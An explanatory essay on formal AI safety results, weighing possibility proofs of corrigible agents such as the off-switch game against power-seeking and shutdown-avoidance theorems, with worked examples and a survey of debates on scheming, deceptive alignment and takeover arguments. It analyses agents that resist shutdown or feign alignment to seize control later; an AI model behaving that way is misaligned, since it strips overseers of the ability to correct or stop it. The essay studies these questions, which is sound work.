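# Do proofs that AI agents can be safe count as much as proofs that they can fail?

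## What a possibility result proves

Some research on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence is mathematical. Researchers build a simple model of an agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of some goal, and prove how that agent would behave. Much of this work concerns whether a capable agent would let people correct it or switch it off. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown and does not undermine people's ability to impose them.

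Two well-known results seem to point in opposite directions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to serve a person but is unsure what the person wants. If the person chooses rationally, this robot never does worse by announcing its plan, waiting, and leaving the off switch in working order. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many environments where shutdown is possible, avoiding it is optimal for most of the goals an agent could have, at least if the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future.

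The two theorems don't contradict each other, because they concern different agents. The robot in the off-switch game learns about its goal from the person's decision. The agents in the shutdown-avoidance theorem have a fixed goal, and their world contains no person whose choices carry information about it. The dispute is over how much either theorem should change anyone's expectations about real machines. A skeptic who dismisses the off-switch result because it uses a toy model seems bound to dismiss the shutdown-avoidance theorem too, since it also uses one. This is the symmetry argument: proofs that agents can be safe and proofs that they can fail deserve comparable weight as evidence when they rest on comparable assumptions. Whether it is right depends on what such a proof establishes.

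### Agents and decision processes

An agent's policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent might meet. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Often the agent cannot be certain which outcome will follow an action, so it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products. The sum is the action's expected utility, and an agent that is rational in the textbook sense takes the action with the highest sum.

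For problems with many steps the standard tool is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states that the world can be in, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every combination of state and action. ("Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present state alone and not on how the agent got there.) A reward function assigns a number to each state. Finally there is a discount rate, written γ, between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards the later they come. A run of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on is worth

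r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and the value of a policy is the expected size of this sum. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats.

A warehouse robot with four states starts at the door, where the reward is 0. From there it can go to the shelves, go to the charger, or enter the off state, and it stays wherever it goes. Each step at the shelves earns 2, each step at the charger earns 1, and the off state earns 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, going to the shelves is worth 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 18, going to the charger is worth 9, and entering the off state is worth 0, so the optimal policy is to go to the shelves. If the floor is wet and the robot has a 60 percent chance of breaking down on the way to the shelves and ending up in the off state, the expected value of that route falls to 0.4 × 18 = 7.2, and the charger becomes the better choice.

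The robot avoids the off state because it earns a reward of 0 there, not because it fears shutdown. If the designers had set that reward to 3, the same robot would switch itself off at the first step, for a value of 27.

Turner and colleagues' shutdown result covers the limiting case where γ reaches 1 and the distant future counts as much as the present. The sum of rewards can then grow without bound, so the agent compares average reward per step instead. On a dry floor, the warehouse robot's options average 2, 1 or 0 per step, and the shelves still give the highest average.

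### Possible under which assumptions

A possibility result is a proof or model showing that some behavior can occur under stated assumptions, without any claim about how often it will. It is a safety result if the behavior is safe, such as accepting shutdown, and a failure result if the behavior is dangerous, such as resisting shutdown. The theorem on shutdown avoidance contains the word "most", but this refers to most of the reward functions that one could write down. The theorem therefore establishes only what could happen with the machines that companies will build.

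Every such proof has the form "if these assumptions hold, then the agent does this". The proof establishes this conditional, but the assumptions need separate support. The off-switch game assumes that the robot aims to maximize the person's utility, the person chooses rationally, there is only one decision, and the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about the goal. The shutdown-avoidance theorem assumes that the world has finitely many states, the agent sees which state it is in, its policy is exactly optimal, and it gives the far future full weight. If one of these assumptions fails, the conclusion may still be true, but it would need a different proof, which may not exist.

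Both teams acknowledged the limits of their results. Turner and colleagues cautioned that their results do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent agents will seek power, and that learned policies are rarely optimal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented their game as an abstract model like the Prisoner's Dilemma, and showed how the robot's incentive to wait can vanish when the person makes enough mistakes. Both teams also wrote that they expected their main conclusions to generalize beyond their models. That expectation may well be reasonable, but neither proof establishes it, and anyone who applies either theorem to real machines relies on it.

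Other sciences have argued for decades about what a possibility result proves. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) repeats a distinction from the philosophy of modeling between how-actually and how-possibly explanations. A how-possibly explanation essentially shows that an outcome is not impossible. The standard example is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of 1971. Schelling placed two types of individuals at random on a grid and gave them one rule: if fewer than a third of an individual's neighbors are of its own type, it moves to an empty square where at least a third are. Everyone in the model is content to live in a mixed area, but after a few rounds the grid still separates into clusters. The philosopher Sjölin Wirling recounts in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?* that this contradicted the hypothesis that segregation must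 come from racist preferences. The model did not show how any actual city became segregated.

A toy model, a very simple and highly idealized one, can be useful without resembling any real system. According to *Emergence* (2025), critics have often dismissed such models as simplistic or misleading when they first appeared, but good ones have historically proved more useful than people expected. That is a fair reason not to reject a model just for being a toy, but a weaker reason to believe any particular one.

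Sjölin Wirling adds a difficulty that bears directly on AI. The word "possible" has several senses, and a result in one sense may be worthless in another. Her example is faster-than-light travel. Showing that it is possible in the loosest metaphysical sense doesn't refute the claim that the laws of physics forbid it for anything with mass. A model's internal coherence isn't enough either, though some philosophers have tried to explain why toy models persuade by comparing their coherence to that of a good novel. Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report* is coherent, but that doesn't show that people could foresee crimes.

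In mathematics, an AI agent exists as long as its definition contains no contradiction. To an engineer, "possible" means roughly that someone could build the agent with available methods and money. A corrigible agent on paper refutes the claim that intelligence as such rules out accepting shutdown. Until someone connects that agent to current methods, it doesn't count against the claim that everything built by those methods will resist shutdown. Likewise, a dangerous agent on paper needs such a connection before it counts against the claim that current methods produce only safe agents.

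### What one example can settle

Participants in the dispute make claims of different logical shapes, and a single proved example bears on them very differently.

| Claim | Effect of one safe agent | Effect of one unsafe agent |
|---|---|---|
| Every capable agent resists shutdown | Refutes it, if the agent is capable | Fits the claim but cannot establish it |
| Capable agents are safe automatically | Fits the claim but cannot establish it | Refutes it, if the agent is capable |
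| Most agents we will train are unsafe | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |
| Some design is safe, capable, trainable and affordable | Establishes it only if that one design has all four properties | Leaves it open |

A single counterexample refutes a claim about every agent, whether the claim is that all are safe or that all can fail, but no number of confirming examples can prove one. Proving that every capable agent resists shutdown would require an impossibility theorem, which Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, define as a demonstration that a problem cannot be solved as described. Such a theorem is as conditional as a possibility proof, and their survey gives little reason to expect one to settle the question. They found that some theorems are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions that limit their use, and they list "uninterruptibility" as unproven,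 with a note about limited assumptions.

A counterexample refutes a claim only if it meets the claim's conditions. A paperweight does not resist shutdown, but it does not refute a claim about capable agents. This is why the shutdown problem, as researchers state it, requires an agent that shuts down when asked, does not interfere with the request, and is otherwise competent. Claims that an agent is unsafe need the same care. An agent that avoids a terminal state in an MDP has avoided shutdown in the model, but it has not necessarily harmed anybody. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which extends the power-seeking theorems, acknowledges that there is as yet no formal understanding of whether or when power-seeking policies disempower other agents.

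The claim about most agents we will train is the one that matters for forecasts, but "most" is easy to misread. Turner and colleagues take any reward function, shuffle which states get which rewards, and compare the number of shufflings that favor one course of action with the number that favor another. For the warehouse robot, the rewards 2, 1 and 0 can be assigned to the shelves, the charger and the off state in six ways. In two of the six, the off state gets the 2 and the robot shuts itself down; in the other four, it stays on. It is therefore correct that most of these reward functions favor staying on. To conclude that a real robot has a two-in-three chance of staying on, we must also assume that the design process is equally likely to produce each of the six arrangements.

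Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, attacks this step. He argues that an agent maximizes its own values, not shuffled versions of them. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If blackmail, at −150, and murder, at −500, also become options, the share of shufflings that favor a crime rises from half to three-quarters, but the man is hardly more likely to commit one.

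The objection is sound against anyone who treats the count as a forecast. Turner and colleagues already acknowledge in a footnote that some arrangements may be more likely than others, and in their discussion that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that this may be hard. But Thorstad has not shown that trained agents will be safe either. His example is persuasive because everyone knows something about how people acquire their values. How machines acquire theirs is an empirical question about training, and counting shufflings cannot settle it in either direction. The off-switch robot doesn't show that trained agents will be safe either, because one well-behaved design in a model gives no information about what share of future systems will resemble it.

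Developers would most like to see a proof that some design is safe, capable, trainable and competitive. "Trainable" means that some known procedure would produce the agent. "Competitive" means that making the agent safe sacrifices little enough performance that people would accept the loss. One example would prove the claim, but it must have all four properties at once. Finding a safe and capable design that nobody knows how to train, and an unsafe one that is easy to train, does not show that any design is safe, capable and trainable. The properties must also hold under the same assumptions. If an agent defers to people only when it is very unsure of its goal, and performs well only when it is fairly sure, then it never does both at once, even if separate theorems correctly describe each behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in their model, where making the robot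 more uncertain than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered its value to the person.

A failure result can eliminate a candidate design or show that a particular property brings a particular danger. It does not refute the claim that a safe design exists, however many other designs are unsafe, unless the proof covers every design that meets some description.

### The results in dispute

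The argument depends mostly on a few results, which differ considerably in how much they assume and which claims in the table they address.

- The off-switch game: a robot that is uncertain of a person's preferences has a reason to leave its off switch alone.
- Utility indifference, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace to Nate Soares and his coauthors in 2015: a correction to the utility function makes the agent expect equal value whether or not shutdown comes.
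- The power-seeking theorems: for most reward functions, in the shuffling sense, optimal agents tend to keep their options open, which includes staying on.
- An extension to training by Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*: under simplifying assumptions, most of the goals compatible with an agent's training lead it to avoid shutdown in a new situation.
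- Attainable utility preservation: a penalty discourages actions that change how well the agent could pursue other goals, so that its impact stays low.
- The quantilizer: instead of taking the single best action, the agent picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a human might take.

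## Three views of how to weigh the two kinds of result

Two researchers can accept every proof in that list and still disagree widely about how real machines will behave. One might give the safety and failure results about equal weight, while the other relies mostly on one kind. Hardly anyone has defended a position in exactly these terms, so some authors appear below under headings they did not choose.

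### Equal weight

Nobody seems to have published the symmetry argument as a list of premises. This version is a reconstruction:

1. A possibility result supports a claim about real machines only as far as its assumptions match the conditions under which people will build and use those machines.
2. The leading safety results and the leading failure results miss those conditions by about the same amount.
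3. Whether a conclusion is reassuring or alarming makes no difference to how well the assumptions behind it match reality.
4. Therefore the leading safety results and the leading failure results support their claims about real machines to about the same extent, and deserve about the same weight.

Few people would reject the third premise, since a frightening conclusion doesn't make a theorem more accurate. The claim that both groups of results miss reality by about the same amount is much more doubtful, because there is no common unit for measuring how unrealistic an assumption is. The off-switch game assumes a robot that already aims to serve the person, and getting a machine to do that is a large part of the safety problem. The shutdown-avoidance theorem assumes a perfectly optimal agent, which no known training process produces in a complicated world. Neither assumption is obviously less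 realistic than the other. Anyone who wants to use the argument has to compare particular results, and may find that some pairs are about equally unrealistic and others are not.

Even without such a comparison, the argument requires critics to be consistent about toy models. But it doesn't establish whether being a toy model is a serious fault.

The symmetry argument gives both kinds of result equal weight but doesn't settle how much, so it comes in two versions. In one, both count for little, because toy models tell us almost nothing about machines that nobody has built yet. In the other, both count for something, because each proof identifies a mechanism, and a real machine may contain either mechanism or both.

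The closest published support for the low-weight version comes from philosophers who studied arguments that AI agents can fail. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* examines instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will find the same means useful, such as staying alive and acquiring resources. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, treats her desires as a random draw from all possible desires, and asks whether rationality alone makes some of her choices more likely than chance. He finds that it biases her toward choices that leave less to luck, toward keeping her current desires, and toward choices that give her more options later. He finds no general bias toward survival, resources or self-improvement, and concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to the prediction that superintelligence will probably end in catastrophe.

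Gallow also distinguishes between something being useful to have and being worth trying to get, which people often confuse. A billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take time that he values more and would probably fail. Similarly, power could be useful to a machine but not worth the effort of getting it.

Thorstad sees another gap in the argument for catastrophe, which must show not only that machines will pursue power but that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. For comparison, most people want their salaries, but few would rob a bank and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Under the heading "Nothing from nothing", Thorstad argues that the case for dangerous power-seeking needs substantive assumptions about how a system works, how well it can learn values,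 and what environment its developers train it in.

Gallow and Thorstad wrote only about failure arguments, so this reconstruction extends their point to safety results. The extension is easy to make, because the off-switch robot's good behavior also depends on substantive assumptions.

One of Thorstad's examples uses a power-seeking theorem to reach a reassuring conclusion. In the models behind these theorems, shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, and agents avoid it because it offers no options. Thorstad replaces this state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in forever but never leave, doing only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then adding Dreamland would be an easy fix for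 the danger. Or the defender could object that a clever agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and wouldn't value the variety. That objection is sensible, but it rejects predicting behavior by counting options, which the alarming conclusion also depends on.

People have argued most openly about counting when discussing scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue its own later. In a report on scheming, Joe Carlsmith observed that almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer, whereas a model that behaves well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. In that sense, more schemers than non-schemers would do well in training, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

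Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody. A network that learns a general rule must behave in a fairly specific way on new data, while one that memorizes its training examples can do almost anything there. There are therefore far more possible memorizers, so by the parody's logic training should nearly always produce one. They do the calculation for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. The number of functions that get all 992 right has about 430 million digits, and the share of those functions that get most other sums right is too small for ordinary mathematical software to compute. Real networks nevertheless generalize to sums they haven't seen.

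Bad networks also exist, though ordinary training doesn't produce them. Belrose and Pope describe work in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on new data. These networks scored almost perfectly on their training examples but no better than chance on other data, and many of them were close neighbors of the good networks that ordinary training produces.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favor any. The rule works for dice because people make them so that each side is equally likely to come up. For most other processes, the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with an old puzzle by Joseph Bertrand. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and someone draws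 a random chord, a straight line between two points of the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? If one picks the two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. If one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1/4. The question has no answer until someone specifies how the chord is chosen, and according to the essay, questions about the likely goals of future AI have the same problem.

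That author distrusts anyone who claims to predict the motives of future systems with certainty, "whether to justify optimism or pessimism". This is probably the closest anyone has come in print to the symmetry argument, although it concerns starting probabilities and not theorems. In the discussion under the essay, the author compares AI training to evolution. Of all possible DNA sequences that would produce something as clever as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce legs, since most would give blobs of brain tissue. Yet evolution produces legs easily. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a training process that selects equally well for machines that don't kill us. The author still allows that counting gives some evidence, though less the further the count is from how developers actually train systems, so on this view both kinds of argument count for something.

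Belrose and Pope go further, but their critics raise sound objections. Evan Hubinger and others replied that a counting argument needn't treat all functions alike. Many more settings of a network's parameters produce simple functions than complicated ones, so counting settings correctly predicts that networks generalize. Whether the same count predicts scheming depends on how simple schemers are. Another commenter noted that a schemer with almost any goal would give the right answers during training, as the best way to achieve that goal later. An overfitted network does badly when tested on new data, but a competent schemer would pass the test. The success of deep learning is therefore strong evidence against overfitting and weaker evidence against scheming.

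Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent. Refuting the counting argument for scheming can't by itself justify a number that low. They also need positive evidence that training steers models away from scheming, and they briefly offer some. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer must change its behavior drastically in response to a subtle cue. If the counting argument was too loose to justify alarm, this kind of argument also needs careful checking before it can justify so much confidence.

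Someone who gives equal weight to both sides still has to decide what to expect. A commenter on the 2026 essay illustrated this with a bet about a separate world whose fate can't affect you. You receive a billion dollars if superintelligent AI doesn't kill everyone there, and you pay one cent if it does. Almost anybody would accept, so almost anybody has at least a rough probability. Gallow similarly asked critics of his way of spreading probabilities over Sia's desires which distribution he should use instead. A developer deciding whether to switch a system on needs a probability too. Giving the two sets of theorems equal weight doesn't imply a fifty percent chance of disaster, or any other particular chance. The chance depends mostly on which kind of agent developers build, which we can't learn by comparing theorems.

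### More weight to failure results

Computer security specialists have long treated evidence that a system is safe differently from evidence that it can fail. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier calls their habit of thought the security mindset. His example is an ant farm that came with a card the buyer could mail in to receive ants. A friend was surprised that ants could be sent by mail. Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address someone wrote on the card.

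Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), brought the idea into AI safety. He contrasts blocking the attacks one thinks of with building a system whose security rests on as few assumptions as possible. For example, an administrator worried about theft might hide the file of users' passwords, but it is safer to store only scrambled versions, from which a thief can't easily recover the passwords. Security then no longer depends on keeping the file hidden.

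Someone with this mindset sees every assumption of a safety result as a place where the design might break. An agent that searches hard for high-scoring plans will tend to find the ones its designers forgot to rule out, even if no hostile person is involved. Thorstad recounts how an agent rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible learned to put a bucket over its head. If a failure result rests on unrealistic assumptions, engineers have wasted some time on a precaution, but if a safety result does, they may have switched on a machine with no protection.

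Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, also have a more specific reason to discount safety results. They argue that corrigibility conflicts with capable goal pursuit. To do hard and novel work, a machine needs general skill at finding ways to reach a goal. Being shut down or having its goal replaced would prevent it from achieving almost any goal, so the skill that helps it get around technical obstacles will also help it find ways around the people who could shut it down. Developers can train it to make an exception for those people, but the exception doesn't follow from anything else the machine has learned, so it may not hold in situations unlike its training. Yudkowsky compares this to teaching a system that understands the core of arithmetic that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. The system might give that answer on familiar problems, but he would expect the exception to fail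 on new ones.

Yudkowsky does not claim that corrigible agents are impossible, so a corrigible agent on paper does not contradict his view. He has written that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He doubts that current methods will produce an agent that stays corrigible when it first becomes powerful enough to be dangerous. He also points to MIRI's failed attempts to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but would not try to cause the shutdown itself. These failures are some evidence that the problem is hard, but MIRI's published work on it considered only agents that maximize expected utility, and other kinds of agent may offer a solution.

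Other authors dispute the argument at several points. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't present a theory that data could refute. Gallow gives a counterexample to the claim that some means are useful for every goal. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible, it would be irrational for her to stop to hoard resources or improve her own mind, because that would delay the milk. The claim that almost any goal gives a reason to resist people is most plausible for goals that reach far into the future.

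Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent would defend its goals against change. Gallow's analysis partly supports Yudkowsky, since Sia leans toward keeping her desires even when they are chosen at random. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, an agent could rationally let people change its goals. It might still resist, since agents often do things that rationality doesn't require.

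Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, has argued for nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's view. He thinks a roughly corrigible agent would want to help its overseers find and fix its remaining faults, so it might become more corrigible over time. The disposition to accept correction would then support itself, whereas Yudkowsky sees it as an exception that is fragile because nothing else in the machine supports it. Neither has proved which tendency would prevail in a trained machine.

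Yet Christiano's own research method gives special weight to failure. In 2021 he described proposing a training algorithm and then trying to tell a concrete, plausible story in which it produces a machine that deliberately works against people. One such story is enough for him to reject the algorithm and look for a better one. The method takes few resources, since nobody has to build a dangerous machine to find a flaw in a proposal.

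An argument Christiano made in 2016 shows how exotic such a story can be. It concerns a machine that predicts what a person would do by weighing many possible explanations of its data. One is that intelligent beings in another world are broadcasting the data. They choose what to broadcast at random, hoping to match the observations of some predictor that is simulating them. If the machine gives this explanation enough weight, the beings can influence our world by inserting a harmful "mistake" at the right moment. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that a simpler explanation is always available, in which the data comes directly from a randomly chosen world and no beings copy it. They also note that Christiano considered his argument possibly correct, rather than likely correct, for the advanced systems that people will end up creating.

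This difference between possible and likely limits what the security mindset can prove. Schneier's habit and Christiano's method are rules for testing designs. A rule that rejects an algorithm because of one plausible story of failure will also reject many algorithms that would have worked, and it is meant to. A fire inspector who closes a theater because of a blocked exit isn't predicting a fire. A long list of rejected designs shows that the test is strict, but not how often those designs would have failed. Yudkowsky and Soares do predict failure, so they also need evidence that training produces the kind of general goal pursuit they describe, and that this goal pursuit overrides corrigibility.

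### More weight to safety results

The case for giving more weight to safety results begins from the fact that developers choose which AI designs to build. Almost every way of bolting aircraft parts together gives something that can't fly, but this doesn't worry passengers, because engineers choose an arrangement that works. Similarly, if developers find one AI design that is safe, capable and affordable, the number of dangerous alternatives makes no difference, provided that nobody builds them.

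Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the off-switch game paper, has turned this into a research program. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he calls for AI that is provably beneficial. It would resemble the off-switch robot but learn about people's preferences from their behavior in general. Researchers would then try to prove that people are better off with such a machine than without it.

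Russell takes failure results seriously, but he treats them as results about the wrong design, machines with fixed objectives. Thorstad quotes Russell's story of a superintelligent system asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumor, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, it refused on moral grounds. A chatbot's statement about what it would do is weak evidence about a superintelligent agent, though it counts against the idea that machines must take every instruction literally. Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives, so a proof that fixed-objective agents resist shutdown supports his case for building something else.

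In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Russell, proposed a related program called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. For software that runs a power grid, the model might describe how the grid responds to each command, and the specification might forbid blackouts above a certain size. The proof would be about the system that actually runs the grid, so the complaint that safety results concern toy agents wouldn't apply to it. But the proof would be only as good as the model. If the model leaves out the technicians, the proof doesn't cover what happens when the software sends a technician a misleading message.

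Cohen and Hutter defend imitation learners, which developers already know how to make. An imitation learner learns to predict, and so to copy, what people would do. Their main argument is that an advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well, and a machine that took control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would allow human extinction if they did. The argument isn't a theorem, but Cohen and Hutter use it to assign the burden of proof. Since training pushes the machine toward a safe target, they say, anyone who describes how it could go wrong must establish "the plausibility of every step".

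Cohen and Hutter then go through six such stories looking for the missing steps. One, which they trace to Yudkowsky, is that a system able to imitate human planning must contain a planner, and that this planner will discover that the best way to achieve its goals is to take control of people. They answer that a planner only produces plans. If it works out which emails and bank transfers would get some computers built, the computers still won't be built unless something sends the emails and makes the transfers, and the story includes no reason why any part of an imitation learner would do so.

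Another story goes back to work by Hubinger and colleagues on deceptive alignment. In it, a network contains an agent with its own goals, which imitates humans during training so that training won't change it, then seizes control after its release. Cohen and Hutter point out that some other part of the network must be doing the imitating, and that during training the hidden agent only approves the result, which takes no intelligence. Training should therefore gradually repurpose the agent's part of the network, and the agent has almost no way to prevent this because it can only approve or not. They concede that the argument is not conclusive and that it depends partly on the network's architecture.

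It is reasonable to ask for more justification when a conclusion is more surprising, and it would be surprising if an accurate copy of a human conquered the world. But failure stories are mostly about how a system could look accurate in training without being accurate, so their opponents can't simply assume that the copy is accurate. Cohen and Hutter argue for its accuracy step by step, but some of those steps also rest on judgments of plausibility, such as which of two explanations would be simpler for a predictor. If their argument succeeds, it shows that such a machine probably won't cause human extinction. It doesn't show that the machine is corrigible, because most people would resist being killed, and a good imitation of a person might likewise resist shutdown.

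But competitors may build something else. Cohen and Hutter largely agree. They contrast imitation learners with agents that plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent as possible, and they say it will be necessary to restrict the spread of the planners. Yudkowsky says that a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later. Developers also have a commercial reason not to stop at imitation, since a perfect copy of a human expert is no better than the expert. They routinely take systems trained to imitate human text and train them further with rewards for success. One good design is enough only if the people who could build a worse one prefer the good one, or if someone can stop them.

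### Where the views part

The disagreement turns on five matters, and a result can do well on one of them and badly on another.

Assumptions are the most obvious thing to compare. Cohen and Hutter object that the published examples of deceptive alignment concern reinforcement learning, and that computer scientists don't usually accept claims about one algorithm based on a study of another. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who extends the off-switch result to chatbots without further argument.

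The formal terms can also mislead. Gallow observes that if "power" means being able to pursue one's ends effectively and at no cost, then power is useful to everyone by definition. Cost-free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, but nobody predicts that superintelligent robots will use them. "Accepting shutdown" can be just as misleading. If an agent accepts shutdown in a model with one button and one decision, we may learn nothing about whether it would deceive the person who holds the button.

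Anyone who hopes that a single good design will be enough has to consider how much performance developers would give up by using it. Researchers call this loss the safety tax, and competing developers are unlikely to accept a large one. People less often ask whether the dangerous agent would be worth building. Belrose and Pope, drawing on Beren Millidge, argue that machinery able to pursue any goal it is given is inefficient, because it has to keep information that is useless for its current goal. If they are right, developers will rarely end up with the all-purpose optimizers that many failure results describe.

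The disagreement about training is more fundamental, because it concerns what a goal is. Belrose and Pope regard a goal as a convenient description of behavior. On their view, a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet has good goals in every sense that matters. Yudkowsky thinks that many different inner goals can produce the same good behavior in training and then lead to different behavior under new conditions. Experiments can inform this dispute. In one, an agent learned to run to the right-hand end of a video game level instead of collecting the coin that always lay there. Researchers fixed the fault by moving the coin in a few percent of training episodes.

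People who agree on all the probabilities can still disagree about how bad an error would be. Someone who thinks the first serious failure could be fatal will ask more of a safety result than someone who expects to notice mistakes and correct them. The second person might run an agent that both believe has a five percent chance of failing, while the first would not.

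## Deference from uncertainty: the off-switch game

A safety result counts for more if its conclusion still holds when researchers relax its assumptions. The off-switch game is a good test case because other researchers have replaced most of its assumptions with less convenient ones since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published it.

Russell has summed up the problem behind the game as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." He and his coauthors looked for a goal that would instead give a robot a reason to leave its off switch alone.

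They found one in an assistance game, a model in which a machine tries to serve a person's preferences while uncertain what they are. The person and the machine receive the same payoff, but only the person knows how much each outcome is worth. (Many papers call the original version cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL.) Uncertainty changes the machine's behavior only if the machine can learn more. Otherwise, it can average the reward functions it considers possible and act as if the average were certain. A person who can switch the machine off is a source of information.

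### Why waiting never loses

Suppose a robot gardener is considering whether to cut down an old tree. The value of this to the owner is U, which is positive if she wants the tree gone and negative if she would miss it. She knows U and the robot doesn't. The robot has three options:

- It can cut the tree down at once, bypassing the off switch, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
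- It can announce its plan and wait. The owner then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

A rational owner lets the robot go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields the larger of U and 0, or max(U, 0). Since the robot doesn't know U, it values waiting at the average of max(U, 0) over the possible values of U, or E[max(U, 0)]. Without the owner, the robot would do best to cut if the average value of cutting, E[U], is positive and switch itself off otherwise, which is worth max(E[U], 0).

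Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must then hold for the averages, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The theorem is that, with a rational owner, waiting is never worse than either alternative, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be positive and could also be negative. The reasoning is the same as for a standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximizes it.

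For example, suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to U = +10 and 0.4 to U = −10. Cutting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The difference of 4 is the expected loss the owner prevents by stopping the robot when she wants to keep the tree.

Waiting is better for the robot only because her decision depends on U. If a faulty switch turned the robot off at random half the time, waiting would be worth 1, half of 2, and the robot would do better to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point by comparing a person who presses the switch with a bolt of lightning.

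### When the person makes mistakes

Owners are not perfectly rational. Let e be the probability that the owner stops the robot when she should let it continue, or lets it continue when she should stop it. Waiting is now worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e. This is better than cutting at once, which is worth 2, only if e is below 0.4. Now suppose the robot becomes more confident that she wants the tree gone.

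| Robot's confidence | Value of cutting at once | Value of waiting if she never errs | Waiting wins only if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.001 |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the limit on e is the robot's chance of being wrong. The robot waits for the owner as long as it estimates that she is less likely to make a mistake than it is. As the robot grows more confident, the owner therefore has to be more reliable for it to keep waiting, even though its goal of serving her hasn't changed.

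Unequal stakes change this considerably. Suppose the robot gives an action a 99.9 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 0.1 percent chance of being a disaster worth −1,000. Acting has an expected value of about 9, but the robot should still defer to a human who errs less than about 9 percent of the time. A confident robot can therefore still defer, but only if its beliefs include the disaster and give it roughly the right probability.

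Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already examined human error in their original paper. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. They modeled a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, letting the robot act with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. If β is 5, the person correctly approves an action worth 10 about 88 percent of the time, but one worth 1 only 55 percent of the time. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they showed that the advantage of waiting is

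σ² × (average slope of the person's approval curve) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the robot).

The slope measures how strongly the person's approval responds to the action's actual value. The first term is therefore large if the robot is uncertain and the person reliably distinguishes good actions from bad ones. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person's interventions were random. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks, and the second term eventually outweighs the first.

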